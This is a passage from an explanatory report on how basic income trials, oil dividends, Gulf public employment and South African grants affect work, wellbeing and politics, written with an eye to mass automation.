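The six-day effect is hard to interpret because Finland introduced an "activation model" in January 2018. It cut benefits by almost 5% for unemployed people who did too little work or training over three months, and it affected more of the control group than of the basic income recipients. The basic income's own effect was larger than six days if the threat of cuts pushed people in the control group into jobs, but smaller if the cuts and extra paperwork hindered their job search. The first-year result, which was close to zero, is easier to interpret because it predates the change.

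The Finnish trial's results do not fit the usual arguments for or against basic income. Few additional people found work because they could keep their benefit when they took a job, but participants also did not stop looking for work when it was no longer required. The trial removed less bureaucracy than its designers intended. Parents, for example, were often entitled to more than 560 euros in unemployment benefits and still had to register as job seekers to collect the difference.

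Kela also ran a telephone survey near the end of the experiment. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the control group. They also reported more trust in other people (6.8 against 6.3) and in politicians (4.5 against 4.0). However, only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group responded, and people who were pleased with the experiment may have been more willing to do so.

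If the difference in satisfaction is real, extra income can't explain much of it, since most recipients received little extra. Security and freedom from the employment office are more likely explanations. This would fit the European retirement study, which suggested that official pressure to find work may be part of what makes unemployment so unpleasant.

Voting records avoid the problem of low response rates. Salomo Hirvonen, Jerome Schafer and Janne Tukiainen found that the basic income raised turnout by about 3 percentage points in the local elections of April 2017, three months after the first payment. Among people on the margin between voting and staying home, the increase was 6 to 8 points. The effect persisted in national elections after the payments ended. The researchers think that unconditional treatment by the state changed how recipients felt about politics. This result bears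 more directly on stability than any other from the three trials, because it suggests that how a government pays people can affect their attachment to the political system even if the amount stays the same.

### Germany: extra money for people with jobs

About 140,000 private donors paid for the German trial, according to *Basic Income Pilot Project*, a page by DIW Berlin, the economic research institute that led the study. The association Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income") announced the trial in August 2020, and more than two million people applied.

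Applicants had to live alone and have a net income of 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month. People on long-term unemployment benefits could not take part, because the state would have cut their benefits by up to the full value of the payment. According to the Basic Income Pilot Project's *Study design*, the organizers made sure both groups had equal numbers of supporters and opponents of basic income.

The researchers sorted applicants into blocks of 32 similar people, using 28 characteristics such as income, debt, health and political views. They picked two people at random from each of 53 blocks, plus one more person, for a total of 107. Another 15 people received the same payments but had agreed to talk to journalists. The researchers left them out because publicity might have affected their answers, so some reports give 122 recipients and others 107.

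Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, checked the employment results against social security records as well as surveys. The share of people with a job changed by almost exactly as much among recipients as in the control group. Recipients reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 3% appear to have switched from full-time to part-time work, but neither change was statistically significant. If the government had paid for the program, it would also have lost about 94 euros a month per recipient in taxes and social contributions, or just under 8% of the payment, though that estimate is uncertain too.

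Recipients applied for fewer jobs than the control group did and were no more likely to change employer, although the researchers had expected them to use the security of a basic income to move to better jobs.

Their wellbeing improved a good deal. The table uses results from *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) to compare each group's change since the start of the trial, in standard deviations.

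| Outcome, averaged over three years | Recipients | Control group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life satisfaction | +0.31 | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Mental health | +0.32 | +0.02 | 0.31 |
| Purpose in life | +0.12 | −0.13 | 0.25 |

These are large effects for a cash payment, and most of the improvement remained 18 months after the last payment. Satisfaction with income was an exception. It rose the most at first, then faded as people got used to the money and eventually stopped receiving it.

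The result for purpose is weaker than the other two. About half of the difference comes from a decline in the control group. Recipients also started with a somewhat lower sense of purpose, and if we don't adjust for that, the difference between the two groups' scores during the trial is only borderline significant.

Recipients saved more than a third of the money and gave 7% to 8% to charity, family and friends. They spent more on travel and leisure, and saw their friends for an extra 1.3 hours a week. They also felt more in control of their lives. Volunteering rose by about 20 minutes a week, but this increase could be due to chance.

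The wellbeing results are self-reported. The researchers had planned to measure a stress hormone in hair samples, but too few participants provided them. The researchers fixed the survey questions before choosing the recipients, but did not list the wellbeing outcomes in the trial's public registration. However, no recipients dropped out during the payments, and their answers about work matched official records.

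A bigger limitation for mass automation is that almost all the recipients had jobs and kept them, so they still had whatever structure, company and status those jobs supplied. Bohmann and colleagues, citing Jahoda's theory, suggest that this helped. The trial is good evidence that money improves the lives of single people in work, but it can't show what 1,200 euros a month would do for someone whose job had disappeared.

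### The United States: less work and a short-lived lift

Sam Altman, now head of the AI company OpenAI, called for an American trial in 2016, when he was president of the startup investor Y Combinator. He was "fairly confident" that the United States would eventually have some form of national basic income. The resulting study, run by the nonprofit OpenResearch, made its first 1,000-dollar payments in November 2020.

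Most participants joined after getting a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month, with no mention of a larger sum. They lived in and around Chicago and Dallas, and in smaller towns and rural counties in Illinois and Texas. Their households had about three members and an average income of $29,900, which the payment raised by about 40%. The control group's $50 helped keep people in the study, and 96% of participants answered the final main survey.

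Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report the results for work. The September 2025 revision gives these effects, relative to the control group:

- Recipients' own income, leaving out the payments, was about 1,800 dollars a year lower, a drop of about 5%.
- The share with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower.
- Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by a similar amount.
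- Total household income, again without the payments, was about 3,300 dollars a year lower. For every dollar received, households earned roughly 29 cents less.

The estimated employment effect is 2.2 percentage points in surveys, 6.6 points in employers' reports to state agencies and 3.9 points when the two sources are combined. The employers' reports leave out self-employment and most gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into either.

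Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or looking for work. Vivalt and colleagues also asked dozens of questions about job quality, from pay to treatment by managers, and found no improvement. Recipients were more interested in starting businesses but did not clearly start more of them. Recipients in their twenties may have studied a little more, though that could be chance.

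Vivalt and colleagues note that recipients' choices show they highly value time away from work. That leisure is a benefit to weigh against the lost earnings that critics of basic income can point to.

Recipients were happier in the first year, but the difference was gone by the second. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that recipients were also less stressed and more likely to have enough to eat in the first year, but not in the second. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but the study found no improvement in physical health, and none in mental health after the first year.

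Another paper from the American trial, *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, reports no effect on political participation and almost none on political preferences. The contrast with Finland may come from who paid. The Finnish trial changed recipients' relationship with a state agency, while the Americans received money from a charity, which gave them no particular reason to think better of their government.

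The payments did not weaken the norm of working either. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients came to value work more and to view people who don't work more negatively. Perhaps those who still had jobs wanted to show that the money had not made them idle. A benefit that makes its recipients less tolerant of the jobless would be an uncomfortable basis for a society with little work.

### Do the results really conflict?

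The estimated fall in working hours was nearly the same in the German and American trials, at 1.3 hours a week in Germany and about 1.4 in the United States. The American estimate is statistically significant mainly because that trial was much larger. The German employment result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 5, which includes the American drop of 3.9. The effect on work could therefore be the same in both trials, although news reports tend to present the German one as proof that people keep working and the American one as proof that they don't.

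There are also reasons to expect some real differences.

The German and American trials chose different people, which may help explain why the Americans cut back on work more. The Germans were single and childless, nearly all had jobs, and they were willing to sign up for a well-publicized study. Many of the Americans were moving in and out of low-paid jobs, which makes it easier to take longer between jobs. The payments lengthened the Americans' average spell without a job from 7.8 months to 8.6. Having children probably doesn't explain the difference, because Americans without children reduced their earnings more than parents did, and by that pattern the Germans should have cut back more than the Americans.

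The effect was also larger in Texas than in Illinois. Jobs were growing faster in Texas, so people there may have felt safer about leaving a job. If so, recipients might be less likely to leave their jobs in an economy where vacancies were disappearing.

In Finland, the basic income replaced a benefit of about the same size, so people had no extra income that would let them work less. Taking a job also paid better than before, which should have raised employment. In Germany and the United States, the money came on top of people's existing income, and an extra hour of work paid about the same as before. Economists would expect people to take more leisure in those trials, but not in the Finnish one.

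American programs with smaller payments have mostly had little effect on work. In a trial that Vivalt and colleagues describe, low-income mothers who received 333 dollars a month were as likely to have a job as mothers who received 20 dollars. Payments of 400 dollars a month for nine months in Chelsea, Massachusetts, had no significant effect either. But payment size can't explain why Germans did not respond more than Americans, because 1,200 euros went further for a person living alone than 1,000 dollars did for a household of three.

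The wellbeing results are harder to reconcile. The German improvements are too large to be due to chance, and the American study was precise enough to detect far smaller ones. Bohmann and colleagues argue that the results differ because Germans had full control of the money, while Americans had to share it with their households and use it to fill gaps in a thinner safety net. Germans already had health insurance, so they could spend the payment on things that changed their lives.

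This is plausible, and it would mean a basic income works better as an addition to a welfare state than as a replacement for one. But nobody has tested it directly, for example by paying each adult in a larger household separately. The German participants had also applied for a basic income by name, and may have been unusually ready to make good use of it.

### What a short trial cannot test

A permanent basic income might reduce work by more than these temporary trials did, because people paid for life would not have to find work again after three years. Participants seem to have had the end date in mind. American participants looked for jobs more actively in the final year, and the fall in their employment began to shrink. In Germany, the small changes in hours and earnings were concentrated in the middle of the three years.

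People who use each payment as it arrives may behave much the same whether a basic income lasts three years or thirty. American recipients used nearly all of the money as it came in, either by spending more or by earning less. The standard economic model, in which people spread a temporary gain over their whole lives, predicts that a 30-year-old would have used only about 10% of it during the trial and saved the rest. Germans saved more than Americans, so their response could change more if they knew the money would keep coming.

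Some effects of unconditional cash take a generation to appear. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* finds that such payments to American families affected how likely some of the children were to vote as adults. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but the amount is far too small to live on.

Donors or existing budgets funded all three trials, so no participant paid higher taxes to fund them. Paying 1,200 euros a month to Germany's roughly 70 million adults would cost about a trillion euros a year, more than a fifth of the country's GDP, before any savings on other benefits. A well-paid engineer might pay more in new taxes than the basic income brought in and would also keep less of each extra euro earned. The trials measured how people respond to receiving a basic income, but a real program would depend at least as much on how people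 like this engineer respond to the higher taxes.

A national program could also change wages, rents and prices. Employers might have to pay more for unpleasant jobs, or might be able to pay less. A hundred recipients in a country of more than 80 million can't affect any of this.

In each trial, the recipients' neighbors, friends and colleagues carried on as before, so the norm of working stayed in place. If everyone received the payments, working less might become more acceptable, which could make life without a job easier but also reduce the tax base.

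The best evidence on this comes from Dauphin, a town of about 10,000 people in Manitoba, Canada. For about three years in the 1970s, every household there was guaranteed a minimum income. The payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar a family earned, so it was not a basic income as this reference uses the term. Only about a third of residents qualified at some point, but the others knew they would get the money if they lost their jobs.

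The economist Evelyn Forget found that hospital stays fell by 8.5% relative to a comparison group, with fewer admissions for injuries and mental health problems. More teenagers also stayed in school until the final year. Forget suspected that the changes spread beyond the families who were paid. For instance, a student is more likely to stay in school if friends do too.

The sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that labor market participation in Dauphin fell by 11.3 percentage points, a much larger drop than in any of the recent trials. They compared the town with recipients scattered elsewhere in the province and attributed about 30% of the fall, or about 3.4 points, to living in a community where everyone was eligible. That is nearly as much as the entire effect in the American trial. Some people apparently found it easier to stop working when their neighbors could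 do the same.

Other work by Calnitsky suggests that residents also saw the program as more normal and less shameful than welfare. This is encouraging because stigma could become a serious problem if automation left many people without work. But the evidence comes from one town half a century ago, and comparisons with other places may reflect differences unrelated to the payments. Dauphin is also only a partial exception to the limits of short trials. The program was temporary, and the federal and provincial governments paid for it, so Dauphin's workers did not have to support their neighbors out of their own wages.

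### What voters have decided

Switzerland voted on a basic income in June 2016. The proposal did not set an amount, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child. The government put the cost at 208 billion francs a year. It expected to recover most of this from wages and existing benefits, leaving a gap of about 25 billion to fill with spending cuts or new taxes. About 77% of voters and a majority in every canton rejected the proposal.

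A survey before the vote suggests one reason. Only 2% of Swiss respondents said they would definitely stop working if they had a basic income, and another 8% would consider it, but about a third expected other people to stop. A basic income can fail politically because of what taxpayers believe about recipients, even if those beliefs are wrong. Trial results could help only if voters heard about and trusted them.

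In October 2025, six months after the first results of the German trial came out, Hamburg voted on whether to run a trial of its own. The city would have paid about 2,000 residents for three years, at a cost of up to 50 million euros. About 63% of voters rejected it. On the same day, a majority backed a stricter climate target for the city, so voters were not simply rejecting every proposal.

Some voters may have rejected the trial without opposing a basic income, because they thought that existing studies were enough or that 50 million euros could do more good elsewhere. Still, even a small and temporary version did not win majority support in a large, left-leaning city.

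Receiving the money doesn't seem to change many people's minds about basic income either. At the end of the German trial, Bohmann and colleagues asked both groups whether they supported a basic income for all citizens, on a scale from 1 (absolutely) to 4 (absolutely not). Recipients averaged 1.93 and the control group 1.96, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

German policy has been moving toward more conditions on benefits. In December 2025 the federal cabinet approved a bill to replace *Bürgergeld*, the means-tested benefit for job seekers, with a stricter one, and planned to bring most of the new rules into force in July 2026. Under the bill, people who repeatedly miss appointments or refuse suitable work can lose their payments altogether. Supporters argue that taxpayers will accept a safety net only if people who can work have to look for work. The Finnish trial, though,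 gives little reason to think that such requirements do much to increase employment.

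## Oil income shared out: cash in Alaska, government jobs in the Gulf

Voters have rejected basic income partly because taxes would have to fund it. Oil income avoids much of that objection. Oil can bring a government billions while employing very few workers. *Meeting the Employment Challenge in the GCC* (Ahmed, 2012) reports that oil and gas employ less than 3% of the labor force in the six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). Alaska pays residents part of its oil wealth in cash, while the Gulf states have shared theirs mainly by giving citizens government jobs.

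### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's legislators quickly spent an early oil windfall of nearly $900 million, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, an investment fund. Politicians can spend its earnings but not its principal. By 2026 the fund had grown to $91.9 billion (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026), or about $124,000 per resident.

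Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to almost everyone who has lived there for at least 12 months. Children get the same amount as adults, and refugees and foreigners with permanent residence qualify too. State law sets out a formula:

1. Add up the fund's realized earnings over the past five years.
2. Take 21% of the total, then halve it.
3. Divide the result among the eligible applicants.

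If the fund earned $13 billion over five years, the formula would pay out $1.4 billion, or about $2,100 each for 650,000 people. The payout is about 10% of the fund's total returns over five years, though Jones and Marinescu describe it as about 10% of average returns over that period.

Alaska pays a dividend to each family member, and the average family received about $3,900 a year in the period Jones and Marinescu studied. Fortune (2025) describes a mother of two whose family's three checks would cover a $2,600 bill with money left over.

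### Did Alaskans stop working?

Almost every Alaskan gets the dividend, so Jones and Marinescu could not compare recipients with similar Alaskans who didn't get it. They used the same method as the Marienthal evaluation, building a "synthetic" Alaska from states such as Utah, Wyoming and Washington to match Alaska's employment from 1977 to 1981.

From 1982 to 2014, the share of people with a job was only 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska than in the synthetic one. The share working part time was 1.8 points (17%) higher, with the increase concentrated among married women. Some of them probably cut their hours, but others may have taken part-time jobs when they otherwise wouldn't have worked.

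Studies of lottery winners imply that a payment of this size should reduce employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that Alaskans offset this drop by spending the money locally, which created jobs. In line with this, they found signs that people worked less in industries that sell to the rest of the world, but almost no change in industries that depend on local customers.

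The margin of error runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3.3, so the study can't rule out the drop that the lottery research predicts. But a mass exit from work is very unlikely given this range. This is consistent with a 2017 survey in which 55% of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on people's willingness to work, 21% said it had a positive effect and 16% said a negative one.

In *Universal Cash and Crime*, Watson, Guettabi and Reimer found 14% more substance-abuse incidents on the day after Alaska's dividend arrived, and 8% less property crime over the following weeks. They found no change in violent crime.

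### Dividends, schools or taxes

Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, so oil paid for most public services. The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. That year Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend, and in 2017 the state supreme court ruled that the dividend formula was not binding because the legislature must approve the spending each year.

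Legislators now set the dividend as part of the budget. Since 2018 they have also used the fund's earnings to pay for ordinary services, under a law that lets the state withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year. The law doesn't specify how to split the money between dividends and services, so money paid out as dividends can't be spent on schools, roads or health care.

| Year | Dividend | Circumstances |
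| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last payment under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Legislature sets the amount |
| 2020 | $992 | Lowest of the decade |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices, includes $662 for energy costs |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes an energy rebate |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Smallest ever after inflation |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 for energy costs |

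In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a Permanent Fund dividend of about $3,900 per person, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Legislators chose $1,000 instead, which was still expected to cost $685 million, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Paying Dunleavy's amount to the same number of people would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than the state's education and health departments combined.

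But cutting the dividend is like taxing every resident the same amount. The difference between the two proposals was $11,600 for a family of four, which is 23% of income for a family earning $50,000 and 2.3% for one earning $500,000. An income tax could raise the same money mainly from people who can afford it, though poorer families would also lose most if the state cut services instead.

Voters have been reluctant to give up the dividend. In 1999, 83% rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. From 2021 to 2026, legislators approved a larger payment in each election year than in the year before. Still, the dividend has lost much of its value since 2015. Nearly all voters receive it, but they also want good schools and no income tax.

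The argument continued in the 2026 election for governor. According to Stone's *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (2026), Walker, who was running again, proposed ending the dividend program with a final payment of $10,000 to each recipient. That would cost about $6 billion, roughly what the state would pay in dividends over eight years at the 2026 rate.

Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, won the governor's race with 50.8% of the vote against three Republicans (Bickerton, 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). He has called new taxes on the general population "basically inevitable" and wants more revenue from oil companies. His victory shows that a candidate can say this and win in Alaska, but Democrats did well nationally that year, so it is weak evidence that Alaskans want to be taxed.

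Kreiss-Tomkins also plans to amend the constitution's rules on the fund. Alaska's constitution protects the fund much better than it protects residents' share of the earnings. *The fiscal amendment*, an opinion column by Keithley (2026), argues that an amendment should guarantee the dividend too. A working group that Kreiss-Tomkins helped lead in 2021 recommended the same.

### Government jobs for Gulf citizens

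Gulf citizens have long had an unwritten bargain with their ruling families. The state gives them secure, well-paid jobs, free health care and education, and cheap fuel, water and electricity. It doesn't tax their wages. In return they are expected to leave politics largely to the rulers.

Foreigners do most of the other work. They hold up to 99% of private-sector jobs in some Gulf states, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Most Gulf citizens can therefore live off an economy in which other people do much of the labor. Many of the foreign workers depend on a sponsoring employer for their right to stay, and they have little prospect of citizenship.

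In 2001 the state employed over 60% of the national workforce in most Gulf countries, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The share has since fallen in some of them. The figures below are approximate because countries count workers differently, and Saudi statistics leave out the armed forces.

| Country | Citizens in public jobs, earlier | Citizens in public jobs, mid-2020s |
| --- | --- | --- |
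| United Arab Emirates | 90% (2001) | Still a majority |
| Kuwait | About 80% (2012) | About 80% |
| Saudi Arabia | About two-thirds (2013) | About half |
| Bahrain | Under half (2013) | About a third |

Emirates7's *Labour force in GCC countries reaches 31.8 million* gives a much higher regional figure, which it attributes to the Gulf's joint statistics office, with 83.5% of employed citizens in the public sector and 14.2% in the private sector. This is hard to believe because, with 5.6 million citizens in the workforce, at most 800,000 would have private-sector jobs, but Saudi Arabia alone counts more than two million.

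### Satisfied employees and a long queue

Public-sector employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees. Chan and colleagues attribute this to job security, higher pay and lighter workloads. People who get these jobs may also differ from those who don't, and the comparison can't show whether state jobs would make people as happy if they paid ordinary wages.

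*Public Sector Employment, Quality of Government, and Well-Being* (2021) compares 84 countries and finds higher life satisfaction where the public sector is larger, but the relationship depends on how well the country is governed. This too is a correlation and may not be causal, since rich countries can afford both large public sectors and many other things that people like.

Chan and colleagues report that many young people in the Gulf have been unemployed by choice, waiting for a government job rather than taking a private one. Government jobs pay so well that a private employer would have to offer a Saudi or Kuwaiti graduate far more than a foreign worker would accept. While they wait, graduates go without the structure and status a job would give them, though many have families who can support them.

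The Austrian job guarantee avoided queues like the Gulf's by paying the minimum wage for the relevant industry and taking only people who had been out of work for months. The Gulf's queues are therefore more an argument against paying far above the market rate for state jobs than against creating them.

### The spending of 2011

In early 2011, protesters overthrew the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah responded with two spending packages worth about $130 billion in total, spread over several years. They included 60,000 jobs in the security services, 500,000 homes, a minimum wage for public employees and a new benefit for the unemployed. The government also banned demonstrations and sent large numbers of police into Riyadh on the day activists had chosen for a mass protest.

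Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and more than a year of free basic foods. It had announced the gift in January, officially to mark national anniversaries.

Saudi Arabia stayed mostly quiet, apart from protests in the Shia towns of the east. Money was at most part of the reason, because the police were deployed in large numbers and the wars in Libya and Syria soon made revolution look less appealing. In Bahrain, the king offered each family 1,000 dinars, and a mass uprising began days later. It ended only after Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support the government. Kuwaitis protested despite receiving the money, and in November 2011 a crowd broke into parliament to demand the prime minister's resignation. He stepped down within weeks.

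Oil income let the richer monarchies keep their promises longer. *The Political Economy of the Arab State* contrasts them with middle-income Arab states, where governments also raised spending and hiring after the uprisings but soon turned to austerity and repression.

### Saudi Arabia after the oil price fell

The price collapse that halved Alaska's dividend also strained the Gulf's bargain. Saudi Arabia was less able to absorb it than Kuwait because it pumps only about half a barrel of oil a day for each citizen, compared with more than one and a half in Kuwait.

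The Saudi government raised fuel, water and electricity prices at the start of 2016, and that September it suspended many bonuses and allowances for public employees. The allowances made up a large part of their pay, and complaints led the king to restore them seven months later. In 2018 the government introduced a 5% value-added tax, and in 2020 it tripled the rate to 15%. It compensated poorer and middle-income households through the Citizen's Account, a means-tested cash payment that reaches around ten million people.

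Saudi Arabia also pushed citizens toward private jobs. Since 2011, a program called Nitaqat has set quotas for Saudi employees by industry and company size. Firms that fall short have trouble getting visas for foreign workers. The economist Jennifer Peck estimated that in its first 16 months the program added 63,000 jobs for Saudis but caused about 11,000 firms to close. Some employers met their quotas by paying Saudis to appear on the payroll without working. The IMF (2015) reported that such quotas had been difficult to implement in the Gulf and recommended making public jobs scarcer and less attractive.

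The shift has gone further than many economists expected. Around 2.4 million Saudis now have private-sector jobs, unemployment among citizens has fallen from over 12% in 2018 to around 7%, and the share of women in the labor force has roughly doubled to more than a third. The state also gave citizens more freedom in daily life, allowing cinemas and concerts and letting women drive.

Saudi citizens did not get a say in government. Police arrested clerics, women's rights activists and the economist Essam al-Zamil, who had questioned the government's plans to sell shares in the state oil company. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that Gulf authorities often met public anger over subsidy cuts with more repression. But Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was also removing rivals and critics for other reasons, so it's hard to know how much of the Saudi repression was about money.

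### Kuwait's veto, and how it ended

Kuwaitis could resist because their elected parliament could question ministers and block laws, although the emir chose the prime minister. In April 2016 oil workers struck for three days over planned pay cuts and briefly reduced production by more than half. The government raised gasoline prices that September, and in the election that followed, opponents of austerity won about half the seats. Parliament then blocked a value-added tax and a law allowing the state to borrow.

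Kuwait's system is generous but expensive. Salaries and subsidies take up more than three-quarters of the budget, and the share of citizens in public jobs has hardly changed. Kuwait can afford this for longer than its neighbors because its sovereign wealth fund holds around $1 trillion for about 1.5 million citizens.

In May 2024 Kuwait's emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. His government passed a borrowing law by decree in 2025, began taxing large multinational companies at 15%, and sold its first international bonds in eight years. It also stripped more than 40,000 people of citizenship, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage. Almost everything the state provides depends on citizenship, so they risked losing jobs and benefits as well as their passports.

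Alaska and several Gulf states face more cuts. In December 2025 the IMF estimated that Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia would eventually need to improve their budget balances by 6% to 18% of non-oil GDP, partly by phasing out energy subsidies. The estimate predates the 2026 rise in oil prices. War also brought Alaska extra oil revenue that year, but this only delays the state's choice between taxes and spending cuts.

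### Does oil make governments less accountable?

The Gulf monarchies are the standard examples of rentier states. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani extended it in the 1980s. Some AI researchers worry that automation could create more such states. Their argument has five steps, and the Gulf evidence supports some better than others.

1. The government receives a large income that few of its citizens help to produce. This is plainly true of the Gulf.
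2. It therefore needs little tax from them. This was true for decades, but Saudi Arabia now has a 15% sales tax.
3. People who pay little tax demand less say in how the state spends its money. Kuwaitis are a clear exception, since they paid almost nothing and still fought over the budget. Saudis began paying more and got no parliament in return.
4. The government uses jobs and benefits to buy support, and to keep unions, parties and business groups from becoming independent. The jobs don't guarantee support. Boston University describes research by Mazaheri and colleagues in which public employees' opinion of the government depended on the kind of job they had, and court employees were more likely to see waste and corruption.
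5. The government can also pay for a large police force and army. Bahrain in 2011 suggests that this may matter most when the benefits fail to keep people quiet.

Gulf rulers have paid close attention to what might make citizens angry. The Saudi king's reversal on allowances is one example. Yet if all five steps hold, rulers should be able to ignore what citizens want.

Individual cases can't show whether oil generally has this effect. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income, religion and region. He found some evidence that low taxes, public spending and repression help explain the link.

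Such comparisons can mislead because oil states may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate oil. Weak or authoritarian governments may also depend more on oil because they fail to develop other industries. To avoid these problems, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo looked at changes within countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they found that countries did not become less democratic as their oil income grew, and in some tests became slightly more democratic.

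Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran most oil industries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalized the industry and prices soared, so rulers got the money that the theory is about. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to change around 1980, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil had made a move to democracy less likely since then.

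This is a good reply, because the theory concerns money that reaches the government, not oil in the ground. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence, and during those decades many non-oil countries became democratic for reasons such as the end of the Cold War. Oil probably helps existing autocracies survive, but the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is much weaker.

### Norway

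Norway's oil money went to a government that voters could remove. When the country discovered a major oil field in 1969, it had been holding elections for more than 150 years, and all adults had been able to vote since 1913. A professional civil service already ran a welfare state funded by taxes.

Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, and the state also owns large stakes in the fields. The net income goes into a fund that invests only abroad, which keeps a sudden inflow of money from driving up prices and wages at home. Since 2001 governments have followed a guideline to spend only the fund's expected return, now about 3% of its value a year, though they can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. The fund was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian.

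Norway's oil fund pays for around a quarter of the government's budget rather than paying citizens a dividend, and people still pay income tax and a 25% sales tax. This arrangement may be more durable than Alaska's because politicians have no separate payment to raise before elections or cut in a bad year. Paying taxes also gives most people a reason to care how the government spends its money.

Norway was already prosperous, had a small population and could learn from other countries' mistakes, so democracy can't be the only explanation. But Kuwait's history also suggests that earlier institutions matter. Its merchants had helped finance the ruling family before oil, and in 1938 they forced the ruler to accept an elected council. He shut it down within months, but the tradition helped produce the parliament of the 1960s. Saudi Arabia had no comparable national assembly when oil money began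 to arrive.

### Are citizens of oil states poor?

In a paper in *Position* proposing taxes on AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". They blame governments that have no incentive to look after their people.

The claim is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The World Bank classes both as high-income countries, and Saudi output per head is over $30,000. Some citizens are poor, although the Saudi government publishes little about them. A UN commission for the region estimated in 2022 that about 14% of Saudis and 10% of Omanis lived below national poverty lines, which were well above the level of abject poverty. Many foreign workers are much worse off, but they are not citizens.

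The claim comes closer to the truth for Venezuela, where about three-quarters of people lived in extreme poverty in 2021, according to a survey by local universities. But Venezuela has far less oil income per person than the Gulf monarchies, and its economy collapsed after years of mismanagement, falling oil production and, later, US sanctions. In the 1970s it was a democracy and one of the richest countries in Latin America.

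Gulf rulers have spent heavily on their citizens even though they don't need most of them to work, partly because they fear unrest. Irwin and colleagues would have a stronger case if they had written about power instead of poverty, because a Kuwaiti civil servant can live comfortably on oil money without having a vote on whether the payments continue.

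## South Africa: mass unemployment with cash grants

Oil lets Alaska and the Gulf states support people without taxing other residents much. South Africa has to tax its workers, shoppers and companies, and a much larger share of its people have no job. Its official unemployment rate has been above 20% almost continuously since apartheid ended in 1994. Few democracies have had such high unemployment for so long, so South Africa is probably the closest existing case to a society with mass labor automation.

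### Who works and who gets a grant

South Africa's official unemployment rate was 33.7% in the third quarter of 2026, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). This narrow rate counts only people who are looking for a job and could start one. A wider rate, which mainly adds people who want work but have stopped looking, was 44.0%. Among people aged 15 to 34, the narrow rate was 47.3%. About 40% of working-age people had a job, or 16.8 million out of 42.4 million.

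The share of South Africa's unemployed who have been out of work long-term rose from 66.9% in 2015 to 79.7% in 2025, according to Creamer Media's *Unemployment rate improves to 31.4%* (2026). The country's unemployment insurance lasts a year at most, and it requires past contributions, so a 23-year-old who has never found a job cannot claim it.

Means-tested grants paid out of general taxes are the main support. The table takes recipient numbers and grant amounts from Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, and the food poverty line from Stats SA's *National Poverty Lines (2026)* (2026). That line, 868 rand (R868) per person a month, is roughly what it costs to eat enough. A higher line, which also covers other essentials, is R2,962.

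| Grant | Recipients in 2026/27 | Monthly amount | Share of food poverty line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old age | 4.2 million | R2,400 | 276% |
| Disability | 1.1 million | R2,400 | 276% |
| Child support | 12.3 million | R580 | 67% |
| Social Relief of Distress | 8.2 million (projected) | R370 | 43% |

Including a few smaller grants, there are 26.2 million recipients, or 40% of the population. The grants cost just under R290 billion a year. The number of recipients has doubled since 2006 under four presidents, and the old-age and child grants have kept up with inflation. Grants made up 11.2% of government spending in 2006, and their share is the same now. No government has seriously tried to take away the older grants, whatever taxpayers say about them.

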